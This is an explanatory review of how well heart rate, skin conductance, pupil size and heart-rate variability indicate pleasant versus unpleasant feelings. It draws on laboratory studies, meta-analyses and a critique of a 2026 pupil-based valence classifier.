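# Heart rate, skin conductance and other arousal signals as measures of happiness

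## Arousal, valence, wanting and liking

Arousal signals are bodily measurements, such as heart rate, that change as a person becomes more activated or energized. Skin conductance, which is how easily a tiny current passes through the skin, rises when the sweat glands become more active. Pupil size and heart-rate variability (the variation in time between successive heartbeats) also change when people are excited or afraid. Psychologists have long recorded such signals in laboratories, and consumer wearables now record some of them around the clock. Joyful moments often make the heart race, but a strong reading does not by itself show that someone is happy. Psychologists separate how activated a feeling is from how pleasant it is, and they separate wanting something from enjoying it.

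Suppose a woman's heart rate climbs from 65 to 110 beats per minute four times in one week. On Monday her partner accepts her marriage proposal. On Tuesday a truck swerves into her lane and just misses her car. On Thursday, three weeks after giving up cigarettes, she smells smoke outside a bar and badly wants one. On Friday she climbs five flights of stairs. A wristband that recorded only heart rate would show four similar rises. Adding a motion sensor would distinguish the stairs from the other three. She could easily tell a friend that Monday was wonderful and Tuesday was horrible, but neither device would record that difference.

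### The two-dimensional map of feeling

In psychology, *arousal* is how activated a person's state is, from sleepy to frantic, whether it feels good or bad. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) maps feelings on these two axes, with valence running from unpleasant on the left to pleasant on the right, and arousal from low at the bottom to high at the top. Excitement, as in the accepted proposal, is in the upper right, and distress, as in the near crash, is in the upper left. Depression, such as feeling heavy and flat a week after bad news, is in the lower left, and contentment, such as lying in the sun after lunch, is in the lower right. A neutral feeling is at the center.

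Russell tested whether people mentally organize feelings in something like this map. He asked 36 undergraduates to arrange eight feeling words around a circle so that opposites faced each other and similar feelings were close together. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted, which a random arrangement would match about once in 2,500 tries. The same students sorted 28 words into the eight categories, and Russell used their choices to compute each word's position in degrees counterclockwise from pure pleasure. "Excited" was at 49°, "tense" at 93°, "sad" at 208° and "calm" at 316°. Another 34 students only grouped the words by similarity, and their groupings gave nearly the same arrangement.

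The map also fitted people's reports about themselves, though less closely. When 343 students rated how well each word described their own day, two dimensions accounted for 46 percent of the variation in their answers. Some of the remaining variation is error, because ratings of single words are noisy, but the map also clearly leaves things out. For example, "afraid" and "angry" are close together on it, though few people would confuse them.

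### How arousal and valence go together

If arousal rose steadily with pleasure, a good arousal sensor would be a serviceable happiness meter. If the two were unrelated, it would be useless for the purpose. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, compared these possibilities and several others in eight sets of self-reports. One candidate was a V shape, in which arousal is lowest at neutral and climbs as feelings become either better or worse:

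arousal = *a* + *b* × |valence|

The bars denote absolute value, so valences of −2 and +2, which are equally far from neutral, give the same result. Fuller versions of the equation let the two arms of the V differ in steepness or starting height. A V with uneven arms fitted best in seven of the eight data sets.

The clearest V-shaped relation between valence and arousal came from average ratings of 956 emotional photographs, on scales from −4 to +4. Predicted arousal rose by 0.79 points for each point of unpleasantness and by 0.52 for each point of pleasantness. A photograph rated two points unpleasant therefore had about the same predicted arousal as one rated three points pleasant. Someone who knew only that a photograph had a high arousal score could guess that it was far from neutral, but not whether it showed a mutilated body or a skier in midair.

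Even the information about intensity is limited outside the picture library. For each data set of Kuppens and colleagues, the table gives the share of variation that the best-fitting curve explained, first in predicting arousal from valence and then in predicting valence from arousal, which is what a sensor has to do.

| What people rated | Arousal predicted from valence | Valence predicted from arousal |
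|---|---|---|
| 956 photographs, average ratings | 34% | 10% |
| Photographs, individual ratings | 18% | 3% |
| 16 photographs chosen to cover the map evenly | 9% | 1% |
| Modern art paintings | 3% | under 1% |
| Feelings right now | 6% | 2% |
| A remembered emotion | 8% | under 1% |
| Daily life, Europe | 1% | under 1% |
| Daily life, United States | 1% | 1% |

The daily-life figures deserve the most weight because wearables are used in daily life. In the American study, palmtop computers prompted 349 students about ten times a day for a month, and how pleasant a moment felt barely predicted how activated it felt. The choice of photographs may also exaggerate the V-shaped relation between pleasantness and activation. A library with many thrilling and gruesome pictures but few serene ones will produce a V however viewers actually respond. When 131 students rated 16 pictures covering the full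 range of pleasantness and activation, the V disappeared and a weak upward line fitted better.

Averages also hide differences between people. In every data set that followed individuals, Kuppens and colleagues found some people whose arousal rose with pleasure, some whose arousal fell with it, and some in whom the two were barely related. A majority felt excited and upbeat when they felt good, but others felt relaxed, and for them a rising pulse would be a poor indicator of pleasure.

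A later and much larger survey makes the V shape less secure. In *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe*, Yik, Mues and colleagues (2023) asked 8,590 students in 33 societies to recall their clearest moment of the previous day. Across the pooled data, arousal rose with pleasantness but stayed flat as feelings became more unpleasant. At face value, this would make high arousal a modest hint of pleasure. But Yik and colleagues caution that only 1,589 participants recalled an unpleasant moment, and that some of the words used to measure arousal, such as "determined," have a pleasant ring. The strength of the relation also varied widely, with valence explaining 5 percent of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43 percent in Beijing.

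### From felt arousal to the body

All these figures concern arousal as people feel and report it. Sensors detect the effects of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, glands and other organs without deliberate effort. It has two main branches. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion by speeding the heart, widening the pupils and activating the sweat glands. The parasympathetic branch supports rest and digestion, and slows the heart through the vagus nerve. Both act on the heart all the time, so a racing heart can mean more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both. Both branches can be active in pleasant and unpleasant states. Sympathetic activity rises with delight, terror and physical effort such as climbing stairs. Parasympathetic activity can dominate when a person is resting, whether they feel content or gloomy.

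*How are you feeling?* (2013) describes two experiments in which the relation between arousal and the intensity of feeling depended on the rating scale. When participants rated their feelings on a single scale from negative to positive, valence was largely separate from arousal. When they rated pleasantness and unpleasantness on two separate scales, the sum of the ratings matched both felt arousal and its autonomic correlates. The two methods differ in how they score mixed feelings. A bittersweet farewell might score 4 for pleasantness and 4 for unpleasantness, giving a high sum of 8, but a single scale would put it near zero and make the accompanying arousal look unexplained. This may be one reason the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal is so weak in the data of Kuppens and colleagues, who scored valence as a single balance of good against bad. However, the sum doesn't show whether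 a feeling is good or bad, because it counts pleasantness and unpleasantness equally.

### Wanting and liking

Thursday's craving is hard to place on Russell's map. The woman is certainly aroused, but it is hard to tell whether the state is pleasant, and smoking the cigarette might disappoint her. *Wanting* is the motivational pull toward a reward, often set off by a cue such as the smell of smoke, while *liking* is the pleasure of getting it. The distinction comes mainly from Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan, who review three decades of evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull produced by the brain's dopamine systems, because it can steer behavior without conscious desire.

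Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. He and his colleagues tested this by using a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the reward-related parts of rats' brains. They judged liking by the rats' reactions to tastes, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of this dopamine never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers infused a sweet solution into their mouths. They could even learn a new dislike for the taste. Losing dopamine had removed the rats' wanting but not their liking. In the reverse experiment, electrical stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat avidly without increasing their signs of liking (Berridge, 2018, *Evolving Concepts of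 Emotion and Motivation*).

Lip-licking in rats is quite different from human enjoyment, but studies in people also suggest that wanting and liking can be separated. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which suppressing dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted a reward but not of how much they liked it. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* describes a taste test in which people with major depression reported less wanting than other participants when they first saw pictures of the food, but no less liking.

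The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls disputes so clear a division between wanting and liking. He holds that a single specification of something as a reward explains both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it, and *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accordingly calls the dissociation only "apparent." Wanting and liking do usually occur together in ordinary life. *Meet OLAF, a Good Friend of the IAPS!*, which introduces a set of food photographs for research, found that ratings of craving correlated highly with ratings of pleasantness and arousal, so asking people may not be enough to distinguish wanting from liking. But the two could share an origin and still separate later, and it is hard to describe the rats without dopamine unless wanting and liking are treated as distinct.

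Wanting and liking are distinct from arousal and excitement. Wanting has no fixed valence or level of arousal, as hunger shows. Berridge describes mice that avoided a flavor researchers had paired with stimulation of their hunger neurons, as if the hunger had been unpleasant, and other mice that worked to switch the same kind of neurons on. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* reports an extreme case. Researchers used laser light to activate neurons in the amygdala, deep in the brain, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch and even nibble the rod despite repeated shocks. The paper presents this behavior as wanting in the complete absence of liking. *Wanting what hurts*, which discusses the same effect, adds that the rats climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, but suggests that they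 may have wanted the rod as an object and still found the shocks noxious.

Wanting can also occur with no detectable arousal, so a heart-rate monitor can fail to detect it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose and one that delivered salt water. The dose produced no pleasure, no feeling of arousal and no measurable change in the heart or circulation. The users insisted that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

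Liking can occur with little arousal. Berridge describes a human infant's response to sugar as a relaxed, rhythmic movement of the mouth and tongue. The pleasure of a warm bath or a full stomach belongs in the contented quarter of Russell's map, where arousal is low.

### Proxies and optimizers

A *proxy* is something measurable that people use in place of what they care about. For example, a company that cares whether viewers enjoy its films might measure their skin conductance. An *optimizer* is any person, product or learning system that repeatedly changes what it does to raise a measured score. Examples include a man who keeps adjusting his bedtime to improve the sleep score on his watch, and a streaming service that tests two versions of its home page, keeps the one that holds viewers longer, and then tests it against a third. No one has to understand why a change raised the score.

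A proxy is less reliable when it is optimized than when it is only observed. An observer of the woman's heart rate doesn't change what happens to her, and if most of her racing pulses came from good news, the reading would be a fair guide to her happiness. An optimizer does change what happens to her, because it repeats whatever raises the score. If the score counts only heartbeats, the optimizer has no reason to arrange another proposal when another flight of stairs will also raise her heart rate. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

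## What each signal measures

Skin conductance, heart rate, pupil size and heart-rate variability differ in which nerves control them and how fast they change. Each also responds to things that have little to do with feelings, such as heat, light, breathing or mental arithmetic. These influences affect how easily an optimizer could raise an arousal score without making anyone happier.

Most laboratory tests of whether a signal follows arousal or valence have a similar design. Researchers choose pleasant, unpleasant and neutral photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard library whose pictures large groups of people have already rated for pleasantness and arousal. They then record the signal while volunteers look at the pictures. In a good test, the pleasant and unpleasant pictures are equally arousing. Otherwise, a signal that follows only arousal could appear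 to detect unpleasantness because the unpleasant pictures were more arousing. When the pictures are matched, a signal that rises as much for a skier as for a mutilated body, and less for an ordinary face, follows arousal, while one that differs between the skier and the body carries some information about valence.

### Skin conductance

Skin conductance rises with sweating, because salty sweat conducts electricity better than dry skin. The sweat glands of the palms and soles respond to emotion as well as to heat. Only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system supplies them, so *Facial thermal variations* (Kosonogov, De Zorzi and colleagues, 2017) treats skin conductance as a robust index of arousal. Researchers attach electrodes to two fingers, apply a small voltage (half a volt in one experiment described below) and measure the current. They report conductance in microsiemens,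 and Kosonogov and colleagues counted any rise of at least 0.05 microsiemens as a response.

Skin conductance responds to a sudden event within a few seconds, but its underlying level changes more slowly. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, Brouwer, van Wouwe and colleagues (2013) presented people with two-minute blocks of arousing or calmer material, and the difference in skin conductance between the two kinds of block grew throughout the two minutes. They suggest this happens because a layer of sweat takes time to build up and because the sweat glands, unlike the heart, have no parasympathetic nerves to slow them.

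Heat is the obvious non-emotional cause of changes in skin conductance. Kosonogov and colleagues kept their laboratory at 24°C, gave each student 20 minutes to get used to it, and asked them to avoid coffee, tobacco and alcohol that day. Few of these precautions are possible in everyday settings such as a crowded bus in summer. Novelty and attention also produce responses, which fade with repetition. The share of trials with no detectable skin response rose from 33 percent in the first half of the experiment to 49 percent in the second. Even a set of ten emotional pictures produced no response about a third of the time, so a flat reading is weak evidence that someone feels nothing.

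The standard result on arousal and valence comes from *Looking at pictures* (Lang, Greenwald and colleagues, 1993). The researchers showed people color photographs for six seconds each and recorded their skin conductance, heart rate and the activity of two facial muscles. Skin conductance responses were larger for pictures people rated as more arousing, while facial muscle activity varied with how pleasant they rated the pictures. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, produced one group for valence and another for arousal. Skin conductance belonged to the arousal group, along with ratings of interest and the time people chose to spend looking, according to Penn State's textbook chapter *Physiological Measures of Emotion*.

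Kosonogov and colleagues put the same point to a stricter test. They chose 20 pleasant, 20 unpleasant and 20 neutral pictures, with the two emotional sets matched for arousal, and showed them to 24 students. They then calculated two separate effects for each person:

arousal effect = (unpleasant + pleasant) / 2 − neutral

valence effect = unpleasant − pleasant

If someone's responses averaged 0.4 microsiemens for unpleasant pictures, 0.4 for pleasant ones and 0.1 for neutral ones, the arousal effect would be 0.3 and the valence effect zero. The students' actual results had this pattern. Emotional pictures produced larger and more frequent skin responses than neutral ones, with no reliable difference in size or frequency between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response* reports that skin responses also grew as pictures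 became more intense, although the subject of the picture mattered too.

The pattern is less clear when researchers use people's own feelings instead of picture sets matched in advance. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) showed 56 pictures to 51 people, who rated after each one how good or bad it had made them feel and how strongly they had reacted. Skin responses were larger when people felt more aroused and when they felt worse. But the more unpleasant pictures tended to provoke stronger reactions, so the two ratings overlapped, and neither predicted skin conductance reliably once the analysis included both. The link with felt arousal was also closer for unpleasant feelings than for pleasant ones. Skin conductance may therefore reflect unpleasant feelings slightly more than pleasant ones, which would make it, if anything,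 a worse indicator of enjoyment.

### Heart rate

The heart has its own pacemaker, a patch of tissue called the sinoatrial node, and both autonomic branches adjust its rate. According to *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2019), the sympathetic effect, carried by norepinephrine, peaks after about four seconds and takes about twenty to wear off, while the parasympathetic effect, carried by acetylcholine, peaks after about half a second and is gone within a second.

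An electrocardiogram records the electrical spike of each heartbeat through electrodes on the skin. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60,000 divided by the number of milliseconds between two spikes, so an interval of 750 milliseconds gives a rate of 80. Optical sensors, such as those on the backs of watches, detect heartbeats from changes in blood flow instead.

Exercise affects heart rate far more than most feelings do. Heart rate also changes by smaller amounts all the time in someone sitting still, because the body adjusts it to keep blood pressure near a set level and because breathing and temperature regulation alter it. When something catches a person's attention, their heart usually slows for a few seconds. Psychologists call this an orienting response, and it explains why people's hearts often slow in experiments that show them upsetting photographs.

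In these experiments, heart rate carried a little information about valence. Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008), in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*, showed 27 students 96 pictures for six seconds each. The students' hearts slowed by an average of 1.76 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures, 0.87 for pleasant ones and 0.81 for neutral ones. Heart rate therefore helped to identify unpleasant pictures, which differed reliably from the other two sets, but it did not distinguish pleasant pictures from neutral ones. Cuve and colleagues also found that heart rate tracked how good or bad people felt, and that felt arousal added nothing reliable once they accounted for this. The analysis by Lang and colleagues also placed heart rate in the valence group.

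The difference is tiny, however. In the experiment by Bradley and colleagues, heart rates for pleasant and unpleasant pictures differed by 0.89 beats per minute, and detecting this required averaging over dozens of pictures and 27 people. By comparison, the pulse of the woman in the near crash rose by 45 beats per minute. Slowing isn't limited to unpleasant things either. In an earlier experiment led by Bradley, the heart slowed most for pictures of threats, violent death and erotica, and most viewers would presumably consider erotica pleasant.

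A bigger problem is that the direction of the effect depends on what people are doing. Brouwer and colleagues found that people's hearts beat faster during pleasant pictures and sounds than during unpleasant ones, in line with most studies of passive viewing. But when Wu and colleagues showed 32 students film clips lasting one to three minutes, heart rate was lowest during the amusing clips, averaging 78 beats per minute, compared with 82 for anger, 83 for fear and 84 for neutral clips. Only the difference between amusement and neutral remained significant after their strictest statistical correction. Brouwer and colleagues also note, in reviewing earlier work, that heart rate generally rises when people recall emotional events from their own lives, whether the memories are pleasant or unpleasant.

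Brouwer and colleagues discuss the explanation that heart rate depends on how active or passive an emotion is. Joy and anger prepare people to act and tend to raise heart rate, whereas contentment and quiet sadness tend to lower it. On this account, unpleasant photographs slow the heart because a person in a laboratory chair can only look at them and feel sad. The same person would presumably react differently to a real attacker. The explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but it was proposed to reconcile existing results. A researcher who knows that someone is sitting still and looking at photographs can infer a little about valence from heart rate. Wristband data rarely include that context, and without it a slower pulse could indicate either more or less enjoyment.

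### Pupil size

Two muscles in the iris set the size of the pupil. The sphincter, a ring under parasympathetic control, narrows it, and the dilator, under sympathetic control, widens it. The pupil can therefore widen because the dilator pulls harder or because the sphincter relaxes. Cameras using infrared light, which people can't see, measure the pupil's diameter many times a second.

Mathot, in *Pupillometry*, distinguishes three kinds of pupil response: narrowing in bright light, narrowing when the eyes focus on something near, and widening with arousal and mental effort. When a picture appears on a screen, the response to light comes first, within about a second and a half. In the experiment by Bradley and colleagues, pupils responded differently to emotional and neutral pictures only after about two seconds, and the difference lasted until the picture disappeared. Pupils may also narrow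 when people expect something bright that never appears, according to *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* (Peinkhofer, Knudsen and colleagues, 2019).

The idea that pupils reveal liking goes back to a 1960 paper in *Science* by Eckhard Hess and James Polt, who showed five pictures to four men and two women. In response to a picture of a partly naked woman, the men's pupils grew by 18 percent in area and the women's by 5 percent. For a partly naked man, the women's pupils grew by 20 percent and the men's by 7 percent. For a mother with a baby, the women's grew by 25 percent and the men's by 5 percent. Hess later argued that pupils widen for what people find pleasant and shrink for what they find unpleasant. If he had been right, a cheap camera could have measured valence directly. *Attitude and Pupil Size*, his 1965 article in Scientific American, presented the response as a measure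 of interest, emotion, thought and attitudes.

Hess and Polt tested only six people with five pictures, too few to support their conclusion, and their method had other faults. In *Replicating five pupillometry studies of Eckhard Hess*, de Winter, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) used the same model of slide projector and found that it left viewers in the dark for a second between slides, which widened their pupils before the next picture appeared. Hess photographed the pupil only twice a second and based his conclusions on averages, without statistical tests. After examining his archived papers, de Winter and colleagues concluded that Hess and Polt had reported their results selectively. They also note that Hess had ties to a marketing company.

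They then repeated the work with 182 students and a second group of 147. In the first experiment they used photographs adjusted to have the same average brightness, and nearly all of them narrowed the students' pupils. Average brightness was the wrong thing to equalize because people look at one part of a picture at a time. In the pictures of a man, the students looked first at his pale body rather than the dark background. Across the ten photographs, the darkness of the spot where students first looked had a correlation of 0.89 with the change in their pupil size a second later (1 would be a perfect correlation).

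De Winter and colleagues showed the second group line drawings instead of photographs, which removed the large dark and light areas. Drawings of naked people now widened the pupils by about 5 or 6 percent in diameter, while drawings of babies, mothers and landscapes changed them by less than 1 percent. Men and women responded similarly to nudes of both sexes. Across the two experiments, only two of fifteen comparisons between the sexes were statistically significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction from Hess and Polt's claim.

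The second group also read single words. Arousing words such as "flirt" and "demon" widened the pupils by about 1.9 percent on average, compared with about 1.2 percent for calm words such as "aroma" and "fragment." Whether a word was pleasant made no reliable difference. Thinking hard produces larger effects. In the two and a half seconds before students gave the answer to 7 × 8, their pupils were 9 percent wider than before they saw the problem, and for 16 × 23 they were 12.5 percent wider. Multiplication therefore widened the pupils more than nudity did, which suggests that wider pupils don't necessarily mean greater enjoyment.

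Bradley and colleagues (2008) ran the most direct test of Hess's claim about pleasant and unpleasant pictures. They converted their 96 photographs to grayscale, gave the pleasant, neutral and unpleasant sets the same range of brightness, and matched the pleasant and unpleasant sets for arousal. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures both widened the students' pupils more than the neutral ones did. The small difference between the pleasant and unpleasant sets was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers looked only at the most arousing half of each set. Wang, Baird and colleagues (2018) found a similar result with faces in *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance*. Pupils widened whether people judged a face pleasant, neutral or unpleasant.

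The matching of the sets may also explain a confusing result from a 1973 study, which linked wider pupils to a slowing heart, as if both responded to unpleasantness. Bradley and colleagues suspected that the study's pleasant pictures, which included a locomotive and several light bulbs, were not very exciting. When they removed the pleasant pictures from their own data, they found almost the same correlation as the 1973 study, −0.33 compared with −0.35. With the exciting pleasant pictures included, pupil size correlated with skin conductance instead of heart rate.

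Pupil size and skin conductance agree when responses are averaged, but hardly at all at single moments. Bradley and colleagues compared the two signals using the students' average responses to each picture. Cuve and colleagues compared them trial by trial and found that neither predicted the other. Wang and colleagues found a relation in the second before each face appeared, but the median correlation was only 0.05. Cuve and colleagues did confirm that wider pupils went with stronger felt arousal, and that valence had no overall effect. The link with arousal was stronger when people felt good, although some participants showed the reverse.

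#### The 2026 classifier

In *Emotional valence through pupil*, published in March 2026, Lee, Park and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed signs of valence in the pupil because they had not controlled for how arousing and visually detailed their pictures were. Lee's team showed 40 students 25 positive and 25 negative grayscale images and described each pupil response with 45 numbers, such as its minimum, its final size and how quickly it recovered. They trained ten kinds of machine-learning model to label the responses as positive or negative.

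Across all the images, the best model was right 57 percent of the time. Its success rates on positive and negative images imply that about 56 percent of the usable responses came from positive images, so a program that always answered "positive" would have done nearly as well.

Lee and colleagues then divided the images into three levels of arousal and five levels of visual detail, and trained a separate model for each combination that had enough data. Accuracy reached 79 percent for images with low arousal and fairly fine detail. They conclude that pupils can reliably indicate valence under controlled conditions, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

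Only seven of the 50 images were low in arousal, and at least two of those belonged to a different level of detail, so the 79 percent is based on at most five pictures. The researchers tested each model on students it had not encountered in training, to avoid rewarding it for learning the habits of particular people, but they used the same pictures in training and testing. Suppose that three of the pictures were positive and two were negative, and that the negative ones happened to have a bright patch in the middle. Everyone's pupils would narrow more for those two, and a model could label new students' responses correctly by recognizing the effect of the bright patch, without having learned anything about pleasure. Lee and colleagues equalized average brightness, but de Winter and colleagues had found large effects of local brightness in photographs treated in much the same way.

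The 79 percent is also the best figure from a large search. For each combination, the researchers tried different models and settings and reported the most successful, which favors lucky results when there is little data. Two of the three accuracies reported at medium arousal were much lower, at 56 and 59 percent. The third was 76 percent, but that model recognized only 13 percent of the positive responses, and its accuracy came mainly from labeling responses negative. A permutation test, which repeats the whole analysis with randomly shuffled labels, would have measured how often such a search finds 79 percent by luck. Lee and colleagues mention this test as future work.

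Finally, nobody asked the students how they felt. The labels "positive" and "negative" came from Shutterstock, the company that sold the images. The paper also gives its main number as 79 percent in the abstract and results but 81.9 percent in the discussion and conclusion. The pupil may still contain information about valence, but a convincing test would use many more pictures, keep some of them entirely out of training, and ask viewers what they felt. Until someone runs that test, the larger body of evidence favors Bradley and colleagues.

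### Heart-rate variability

In a healthy person at rest, the interval between heartbeats varies. It shortens a little as the person breathes in and lengthens as they breathe out, and it also changes in slower cycles. Brouwer and colleagues describe three frequency bands. Changes at 0.02 to 0.06 cycles per second come from processes such as temperature regulation, those at 0.07 to 0.14 from the control of blood pressure, and those at 0.15 to 0.50 (9 to 30 breaths a minute) from breathing. Sympathetic nerves act too slowly to affect the fastest band, so researchers use it as an indicator of parasympathetic activity.

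The most common summary of these fast changes is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For *n* intervals between beats, written *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, it is

RMSSD = √[((*I*₂ − *I*₁)² + (*I*₃ − *I*₂)² + … + (*I*ₙ − *I*ₙ₋₁)²) / (*n* − 1)]

For four intervals between heartbeats of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the successive differences are +50, −60 and +50. Their squares are 2,500, 3,600 and 2,500, with a mean of 2,866.7. The square root of that mean is the RMSSD, 53.5 milliseconds. The average interval is 820 milliseconds, or about 73 beats per minute. Four intervals of exactly 820 milliseconds would give the same heart rate but an RMSSD of zero.

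Slow drifts have little effect on RMSSD because the formula compares only neighboring intervals. Intervals of 800, 810, 820 and 830 give an RMSSD of just 10, although the heart is steadily slowing. Squaring the differences also makes the measure very sensitive to errors. If a sensor missed the beat between the second and third intervals in the first example, it would record 800, 1,640 and 840, and the RMSSD would jump from 53.5 to about 820. In practice, researchers want at least a minute of data, so RMSSD can't register a momentary thrill as skin conductance can.

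Breathing is the main non-emotional cause of changes in heart rate variability. Slow, deep breaths sharply increase variability, whatever the person feels. Mental work tends to reduce it, because the heart then adjusts less closely to blood pressure. These effects complicate both laboratory measurements and the stress scores that watches compute from heartbeats.

In a small experiment by Brouwer and colleagues, heart-rate variability rose with excitement, contrary to the common assumption that it falls. Eleven people, ten of whom provided usable heart data, were shown blocks of pictures with sounds. RMSSD was higher during the more arousing blocks, such as those with skydivers and plane crashes, than during calmer ones. Whether a block was pleasant made no detectable difference. The researchers divided each RMSSD by the average interval between heartbeats, so the result was not just a side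 effect of slower heartbeats, which leave more room for variation. But the result was only just statistically significant, and the average difference had disappeared by the second minute. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken a few deep breaths during the exciting blocks. They also mention a study of erotic pictures that corrected for breathing and still found an increase.

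Wu and colleagues got a different result in their film experiment. For each emotion, they calculated RMSSD from the last minute of the clip that each student had found strongest. The students rated their arousal from 1 to 7.

| Type of clip | Felt arousal | RMSSD (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.2 | 91 |
| Anger | 4.1 | 111 |
| Fear | 5.0 | 81 |
| Amusement | 5.1 | 155 |

Amusement and fear were almost equally arousing, yet RMSSD was nearly twice as high during amusement. RMSSD was also somewhat higher for anger than for fear, although both are unpleasant. Wu and colleagues therefore propose that RMSSD has more to do with whether an emotion makes people approach or avoid something than with valence, so it may not provide the information about valence that skin conductance lacks. With the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between amusement and fear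 remained significant, so the ranking of the other emotions is uncertain.

Laughter may explain part of the result. Laughing makes people shake and breathe irregularly, and Wu and colleagues didn't record breathing. An average of 155 milliseconds is also surprisingly high, since healthy adults at rest more often have values of a few tens of milliseconds. Movement can make software misread heartbeats, and a few errors like the one in the example above would inflate an average. The students' slightly slower heart rates during amusement can't account for it, because the intervals between beats were only about 6 percent longer than during fear.

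Other studies found decreases instead. According to the review by Brouwer and colleagues, variability generally falls with fear and with stress at work. In one experiment they cite, the fast, breathing-related part of variability fell when people relived happy events from their own lives, as well as frightening and sad ones. These results may differ from those with pictures and films because people breathe differently, or because they are reliving something rather than watching it. A change in RMSSD is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the person was doing. Whether people with higher variability at rest have greater well-being in general is a separate question.

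## Can several signals together tell pleasant from unpleasant?

Each of these signals is ambiguous by itself, but a combination of them might distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions. Suppose that fear always sped up the heart and cooled the hands, while joy sped up the heart and warmed them. Heart rate alone would not distinguish fear from joy, but a wristband that also measured temperature would. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether real emotions produce such distinct patterns, and engineers are now testing the idea with machine learning.

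### Fingerprints or populations

The psychologist Robert Levenson and others hold that each basic emotion has its own pattern of autonomic activity. According to *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, this view follows from the function of emotions, since a response that evolved to deal with one kind of threat or opportunity should prepare the body in its own way. Brouwer and colleagues attribute to Gerhard Stemmler the similar argument that emotions have different goals and so require different mixtures of sympathetic and parasympathetic activity.

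*Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (Kreibig, 2010), a leading statement of the case for combining signals, reviews 134 studies and lists a typical bodily response for each of 16 emotions. In contentment, for example, sympathetic activity falls and parasympathetic activity rises, while happiness shows the opposite pattern and amusement raises both. If these patterns were reliable, a good set of sensors could recognize even quiet pleasures such as contentment.

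Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University disagrees. In her theory of constructed emotion, instances of the same emotion vary and share no bodily pattern, because the body prepares for what a person is about to do, and people do different things in the same emotion. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, a study of daily life, gives the example that freezing in fear and laughing in fear may need different patterns of bodily activity, while smiling in anger and smiling in happiness may have much in common.

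Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, set out what each side should expect. If fingerprints exist, different studies of fear should find similar bodily changes, and these should differ from the changes in anger or happiness. If Barrett's population view is right, studies of the same emotion should disagree by more than chance, and differences in laboratory method should explain little of the disagreement. Her view is hard to refute, though, because it also allows for a computer program that tells emotions apart. The program might be using a statistical summary that fits no single case, just as no American family has the average of 3.13 members.

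A happiness meter could work without a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion, as long as pleasant states as a group differed reliably from unpleasant ones. Fear and anger, for example, could look identical.

### What the pooled laboratory studies found

Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies in which researchers tried to make healthy adults angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad, or showed them something neutral. They expressed each average bodily change from a resting baseline as an effect size, *d*, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings spread). A *d* of 0.5 means that the average reading rose by half a standard deviation. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

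| Signal | Happiness | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.52) | 0.49 (0.23 to 0.76) |
| Heart-rate variability | 0.19 (−0.17 to 0.55) | 0.45 (−0.11 to 1.06) |
| Skin conductance, brief responses | 0.50 (0.12 to 0.89) | 0.61 (0.20 to 1.03) |
| Skin conductance, overall level | 0.35 (0.10 to 0.62) | 0.19 (−0.16 to 0.55) |
| Breathing rate | 0.47 (0.13 to 0.83) | 0.91 (0.31 to 1.58) |
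| Systolic blood pressure | 0.37 (−0.01 to 0.76) | 0.57 (0.12 to 1.04) |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.88) | 0.14 (−0.31 to 0.60) |

All the averages are increases, and the two ranges overlap in every row. The gap between happiness and fear in heart rate is 0.16 standard deviations. If single readings in the two states differed by that much and followed a bell curve, the best cutoff would sort about 53 percent of them correctly, versus 50 percent for a coin toss. A device that took the wearer's resting heart rate into account might do somewhat better.

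Breathing rate and diastolic blood pressure look more promising, but neither separates happiness from every unpleasant emotion. Breathing sped up about twice as much in fear as in happiness, but the increase in sadness (0.41) was close to that in happiness. Diastolic pressure rose more in happiness than in fear, but it rose just as much in anger (0.57).

The studies also disagreed with one another, as Barrett would expect. About 83 percent of the variation in heart rate results for fear came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The happiness effects may be overestimated, because studies that find nothing often go unpublished. When Siegel and colleagues assumed that this bias was severe, the average effect across all signals fell from 0.32 to 0.18 for happiness and from 0.47 to 0.35 for fear.

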